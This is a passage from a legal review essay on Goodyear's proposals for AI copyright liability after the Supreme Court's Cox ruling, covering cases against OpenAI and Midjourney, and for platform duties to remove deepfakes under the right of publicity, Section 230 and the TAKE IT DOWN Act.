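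Goodyear prefers duties that begin after the harm because a provider can't evaluate every possible prompt and output in advance, and trying to do so could cost new companies too much. Under a negligence standard, a provider would only have to take reasonable care. But courts would have to decide what was reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, and a small company might prefer a clear duty to respond to notices. Still, negligence addresses how often AI systems infringe, which developers can control.

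### What *Cox* changed

Notice-and-revision relied on the old test for contributory infringement, which required knowledge and material contribution. In March 2026, *Cox* replaced that test with one that requires inducement or a service tailored to infringement. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so a developer that ignored the notice about "Love Story" would apparently not be a contributory infringer. In its advisory *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter draws the same lesson for AI developers generally and expects future cases to depend on how companies design and market their products and what they say about them internally.

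A limited form of the duty may survive in the lower courts. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 takedown notices. A federal court in California let the claims proceed, distinguishing *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) infers that companies that ignore concrete notices may still face viable claims. But this early ruling took the photographer's allegations as true, and it is hard to reconcile with what the Supreme Court said about knowledge and inaction. Even if other courts follow it, a developer could probably satisfy them with a half-hearted filter, much as Cox's half-hearted warnings were enough.

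Frankfurt Kurnit also describes *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, in which authors alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA argued that its software as a whole had many lawful uses, but the court considered only the scripts and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. By this reasoning, a plaintiff might succeed against a single feature of an AI product. This wouldn't help Swift, whose complaint would be about a chatbot's ordinary ability to write lyrics.

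*Cox* quickly changed the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. In March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss newspapers' claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the contributory claim and the Times dropped it, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reported in June. In August, Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories of contributory infringement, including one against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

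Direct infringement has become more important as a result, because it doesn't require intent and *Cox* didn't change it. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that Stein had already held in December 2025 that plaintiffs can state a viable claim by alleging infringement in AI outputs. Developers can respond that they lacked volition, which is Goodyear's second premise.

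If courts accepted Goodyear's argument about volition now, its combination with *Cox* would hurt copyright owners in a way he did not intend. He wanted to relieve developers of direct liability and give owners notice-and-revision in exchange. Developers would get that relief, but *Cox* would take away most of what owners were meant to receive. Congress could restore it by statute.

### Court rulings on AI outputs

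Courts in China and Germany have held AI providers responsible for what their systems produced. In early 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a provider whose service generated images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. Goodyear describes this as the first ruling on copyright infringement and generative AI. The court ordered the provider to stop ordinary prompts from producing such images, which is close to the remedy that notice-and-revision would require. Unlike under notice-and-revision, the provider also had to pay for past infringement.

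In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. Goodyear might have treated a user who asks for a particular song as having volition, but the court held OpenAI responsible rather than the user, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design and its memorization of the songs. Neither court needed to treat the AI system as a legal person.

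The closest American test is *Disney v. Midjourney*, which Disney and Universal filed in June 2025 against the company behind a popular image generator. Radel-Cormann (2025) reports in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* that the studios accused Midjourney of both direct and secondary infringement. One of their examples was the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie".

Unlike Shane, a user who types that prompt has named the character, which gives Midjourney a good argument that the user caused the copying and that Midjourney could be liable only secondarily. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *Talkin Bout AI Generation*, observed that a developer's secondary liability can depend on what users type. Secondary claims are much harder to prove after *Cox*, so developers now have a reason to blame their users. There may be very many prompts that name characters. Tushnet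 (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, quotes a June 2026 ruling that the case involves "tens of millions of subscriber prompts" associated with the studios' works.

In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, relying on *Cox*. The studios replied that the motion ignored their vicarious liability theory and that their complaints were full of evidence of intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered that none of this amounted to the clear, affirmative encouragement that inducement requires, as MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reported.

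The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If Midjourney won the motion, the direct claim would remain. A September order requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model. That evidence could help a court decide how far Midjourney's own choices caused the infringing outputs.

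## Deepfakes and the duty to remove them

In Goodyear's copyright proposals, a company's duty to act begins when it learns of a particular infringement. *Dignity and Deepfakes*, which the Arizona State Law Journal posted in January 2026, applies the same idea to fake images of people. He argues that a site should have to remove a harmful deepfake once the victim reports it, or risk paying damages. His copyright proposals use notice to limit companies' liability, but the same rule would increase their liability for deepfakes because federal law already protects sites from most of those claims.

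Goodyear's definition of a deepfake covers fake endorsements and speech as well as fake nudes. In one of his examples, a high school athletic director in Maryland faked a recording in which the school's principal seemed to shout racist and antisemitic slurs. The principal's employer briefly suspended him.

Goodyear calls the resulting injury dignitary harm. Victims lose control over how others see them, their reputations suffer, and they may withdraw from other people out of shame. These injuries are easy to recognize without a theory of dignity, though Goodyear admits that philosophers have never agreed on what dignity means, and one has called the concept useless.

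Goodyear relies on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control certain uses of one's name, image or other marks of identity. Courts now treat it mainly as a way for people to control the commercial value of their fame.

### The camera and the deepfake

The Kodak camera, which went on sale in 1888, let amateurs photograph strangers without asking, and mass-market newspapers could print the pictures. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice, responded by proposing a right to privacy. Goodyear traces the right of publicity to their article. He compares generative AI to the camera and the internet to the press. He concludes that the law should focus on the spread of an image, and should protect feelings and reputation as well as income.

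The parallel fits people's fears better than it fits the legal response. In 1902, New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had used on 25,000 advertisements. After a public outcry, the legislature created a right of privacy in 1903, but only against uses for advertising or trade. Most of the other early cases also involved advertisements. The new right therefore restricted advertisers like the flour company but did little about amateurs with Kodaks. Students who use apps to undress people in photos are much more like those amateurs.

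Unlike a snapshot, a deepfake also shows an invented event, which helps Goodyear's argument because the public has less interest in seeing it. But a newspaper editor chose each picture and could be sued for it, while a social media site hosts millions of posts that nobody there has looked at. The history supports protecting dignity but offers no model for a host's liability, so Goodyear takes that part of his proposal from trademark law.

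### Getting past Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a website is not the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Courts have relied on it to dismiss claims against sites for defamation, invasion of privacy, fraud and much else. A victim can still sue whoever posted the deepfake, but that can take years, and the image may keep circulating even if the victim wins.

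Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Copyright and trademark claims fall within it, but most victims don't own the copyright in the photo behind the deepfake, and very few people have a trademark in their own face. Goodyear would instead use the right of publicity, which courts increasingly call intellectual property.

Courts disagree about whether this works. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, which leaves sites immune from state publicity claims. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, let a newscaster's publicity claim go ahead. The parties settled, so no court decided what Facebook should have done about the image. Some states have tried to help by labeling the right of publicity as intellectual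 property in their own statutes. But as Rothman points out in *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026), a state can't decide what a federal statute means.

A deeper problem is that Goodyear needs the right to count as intellectual property, so that it escapes Section 230, and also to protect dignity, so that it helps people whose faces have no commercial value. In 2023 a federal court in New York held that Section 230 blocked claims under that state's law because the law addresses injury to the person, not to property. The more Goodyear persuades courts that the right is about dignity, the easier it becomes for a site to argue that Section 230 blocks claims under it.

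Goodyear answers that intellectual property can have both economic and dignitary aims. That position is reasonable, but his own search of case law shows that few courts have adopted it. Of more than 220 decisions that discussed the right of publicity near the words "intellectual property," only eleven mentioned dignity.

### What a site would have to do

Escaping Section 230 only removes a defense. The victim must still show that the user violated the right of publicity, which generally means that the user:

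1. used the victim's identity,
2. did so for the user's own advantage,
3. had no consent, and
4. caused an injury.

The rule would protect everyone, famous or not. The main obstacle is the second element, because some states, including New York, count only commercial advantages. Goodyear prefers California's common law, which covers uses for the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise". He reasons that people who make deepfakes choose their victims out of motives such as lust, revenge or money. But satirists also choose their targets on purpose. If any motive counts as an advantage, this element excludes almost nothing, and courts have to rely on free-speech law to separate harmful deepfakes from the rest.

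Courts use at least five tests to balance publicity rights against free speech. Under such tests, they have refused to protect T-shirts with a plain drawing of the Three Stooges but have protected trading cards that caricatured baseball players. Goodyear suggests that courts could also consider how much harm a deepfake does, what its maker intended and whether the use was commercial. In the journal's short summary, he says that platforms should remove "improper deepfakes". In practice, these would be deepfakes that meet all four elements and fail the free-speech test.

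Goodyear models the site's own duty on *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that eBay had to act on particular listings it knew were counterfeit, but wasn't liable merely for knowing that some sellers were dishonest. A deepfake victim would likewise send the site a notice identifying the image. If the image was unlawful, the site would have to remove it, and courts could also require the site to block exact copies. The site wouldn't have to search for other deepfakes. He sets no deadline for removal, leaving such details to the courts.

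Very little precedent supports holding a site liable in this way, and *Cox* has since made the argument harder. Two days after that ruling, Lawfare published a short version, *Kodak to Deepfakes*, in which Goodyear (2026) still assumes that a site can be liable for ignoring a notice. State courts don't have to follow *Cox* in publicity cases, because it interpreted federal copyright law, but sites will certainly ask them to.

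### A student's case

Suppose some classmates use an app to turn a 19-year-old student's beach photo into a realistic nude and post it on a large social media site. She reports it. She is recognizable, she didn't consent, and the image has humiliated her. The classmates did it for their own amusement, which is an advantage in Goodyear's sense. The picture doesn't comment on anything of public concern, so free speech is a weak defense. Under Goodyear's proposal, the site would have to remove the picture, and she could sue if it refused.

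Whether she could do this under current law depends on where she sues. California's common law suits her claim against the classmates very well, but California is in the Ninth Circuit, where Section 230 would protect the site. In New York the publicity claim would probably fail even against the classmates, because they weren't advertising or selling anything.

This student would probably have a stronger claim in Tennessee. The state's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers anyone who makes a person's likeness available to the public knowing that the use is unauthorized, even if it is not commercial. A federal court there has suggested, without having to decide the point, that publicity claims fall outside Section 230. Goodyear presents his approach as an alternative to waiting for Congress, and he acknowledges that it depends on contested points of law. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles them,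 his approach would help this student only in some states.

### Identity as property

The Tennessee statute also treats a person's name, voice and likeness as property that they can freely sell. Rothman, whose history of the right of publicity Goodyear relies on heavily, has long objected to such rules. If somebody else owns your likeness, they can approve deepfakes of you that you never agreed to. She calls these "deceptively-authorized" deepfakes and thinks they do the same harm as unauthorized ones.

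One of Rothman's examples is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a lawsuit by two voice actors. A software company paid them for recordings that it said were for research only, then cloned their voices and offered the clones to its customers. She thinks that minors, student athletes and aspiring performers are especially likely to sign away too much. Almost everyone else has accepted terms of service that let a site modify their photos.

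Goodyear shares much of this concern. He criticizes the NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right over digital replicas, for letting people transfer that right, since a company that buys it may not care about the person's dignity. He would accept the intellectual property label mainly as a way around Section 230. This mostly answers Rothman's objection, because Section 230's exception for intellectual property doesn't require that a right can be sold. Courts that treat a person's face as property for this purpose might still do so for others. A federal statute could avoid this by exempting publicity claims from Section 230 while forbidding people to sell the right.

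Rothman also asks whether a deepfake deceives the public, which is mostly irrelevant to the right of publicity. If a celebrity consents to a fake video that fools millions of viewers, nobody has violated the celebrity's rights, so Goodyear's proposal would not help those viewers.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Since May 2026, the student has had a simpler remedy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires sites that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The student wouldn't have to prove that her classmates gained an advantage, and it wouldn't matter which state she lived in.

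If the site ignored her, however, only the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the removal duty. Goodyear argues that victims should be able to sue, because laws that only the government can enforce tend to produce few cases. He is probably right, but a right to sue helps a student less than it helps a film star. Rothman notes that ordinary people may struggle to prove damages, and that not all states offer statutory damages or make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

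Goodyear's approach would add much more protection for the Maryland principal, because the Act covers only intimate images and not a fake recording of racist slurs. Goodyear considers the Act likely unconstitutional because its removal duty has no exceptions for parody or matters of public concern. If a court struck down that duty, the right of publicity would become important for fake nudes as well.

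A University of Michigan experiment supports his view that sites respond to legal risk. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), a team led by Li Qiwei posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. The researchers reported 25 as copyright infringements and the other 25 under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

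The experiment was small, involved one site and took place before the Act. Still, the difference could hardly have been larger. The likeliest explanation is that X could lose its safe harbor by ignoring a copyright notice but faced no penalty for ignoring its own policy. The result is also a little worrying because the Copyright Office won't register purely AI-generated images, so X may have removed 25 pictures in which nobody owned a copyright, apparently without checking very carefully.

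### Over-removal

Critics of takedown laws expect this. Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the Act a weapon of mass censorship. Eric Goldman, another law professor, published it on his blog and added his own comments. He lists what a site has to work out within 48 hours, including whether the person complaining is the one in the picture, whether they consented and whether free speech protects the post. The site then has to do the same for every copy. Deleting everything immediately is cheaper and safer, so anyone who dislikes a post can exploit the law by sending a false notice.

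Miers and Goldman think the Act is even worse in this respect than the copyright system. Unlike the Act, copyright law penalizes false notices, at least on paper, and has a procedure for restoring posts that a site removed by mistake. A site that ignores a copyright notice loses only its safe harbor, but ignoring a notice under the Act can itself be a violation.

Goodyear's approach would be better than the Act on some of these points. It has no 48-hour deadline, and a site that refused a bad notice could defend its decision in court. But sites would have the same basic incentive to remove posts, since they could owe damages for leaving a post up and would risk almost nothing by removing it. Goodyear concedes that platforms generally remove posts before checking whether the notices are valid. He suggests that they could let users contest removals, punish people who send false notices, and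 automatically block only exact copies of a reported deepfake. He adds that trying to suppress a post often draws more attention to it, but that wouldn't help someone whose post was removed before anyone saw it.

Limiting automatic blocking to exact copies is the most useful of these safeguards, but an exact copy can appear in a news report about the deepfake. Goodyear is inconsistent about this. He says his rule shouldn't bar news reporting, but also that losing some of it might be acceptable given the harm deepfakes do. A procedure for contesting removals would also help, but only a statute could reliably protect a site that restored a post, and Goodyear wanted a solution that didn't need Congress.

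The breadth of his proposal makes over-removal a bigger risk. One of Miers's examples is an AI-generated video of Trump kissing Elon Musk's feet. The video isn't an intimate image under the Act, so a careful site could refuse to remove it. Under Goodyear's rule, it would count as using both men's likenesses without their consent, and the site would have to decide whether it was parody. The right of publicity also covers genuine images, so a politician caught on camera could send a notice without claiming that the video was fake.

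Goodyear replies that the harm to victims outweighs the risk of abuse. That is convincing for fake nudes, which rarely express anything words couldn't, but much less so for political clips. Courts could reduce the problem by requiring removal only when a deepfake is sexual or would make a reasonable viewer believe the person really said or did what it shows. The student and the principal would still have a claim, and the video of Trump and Musk could stay up.
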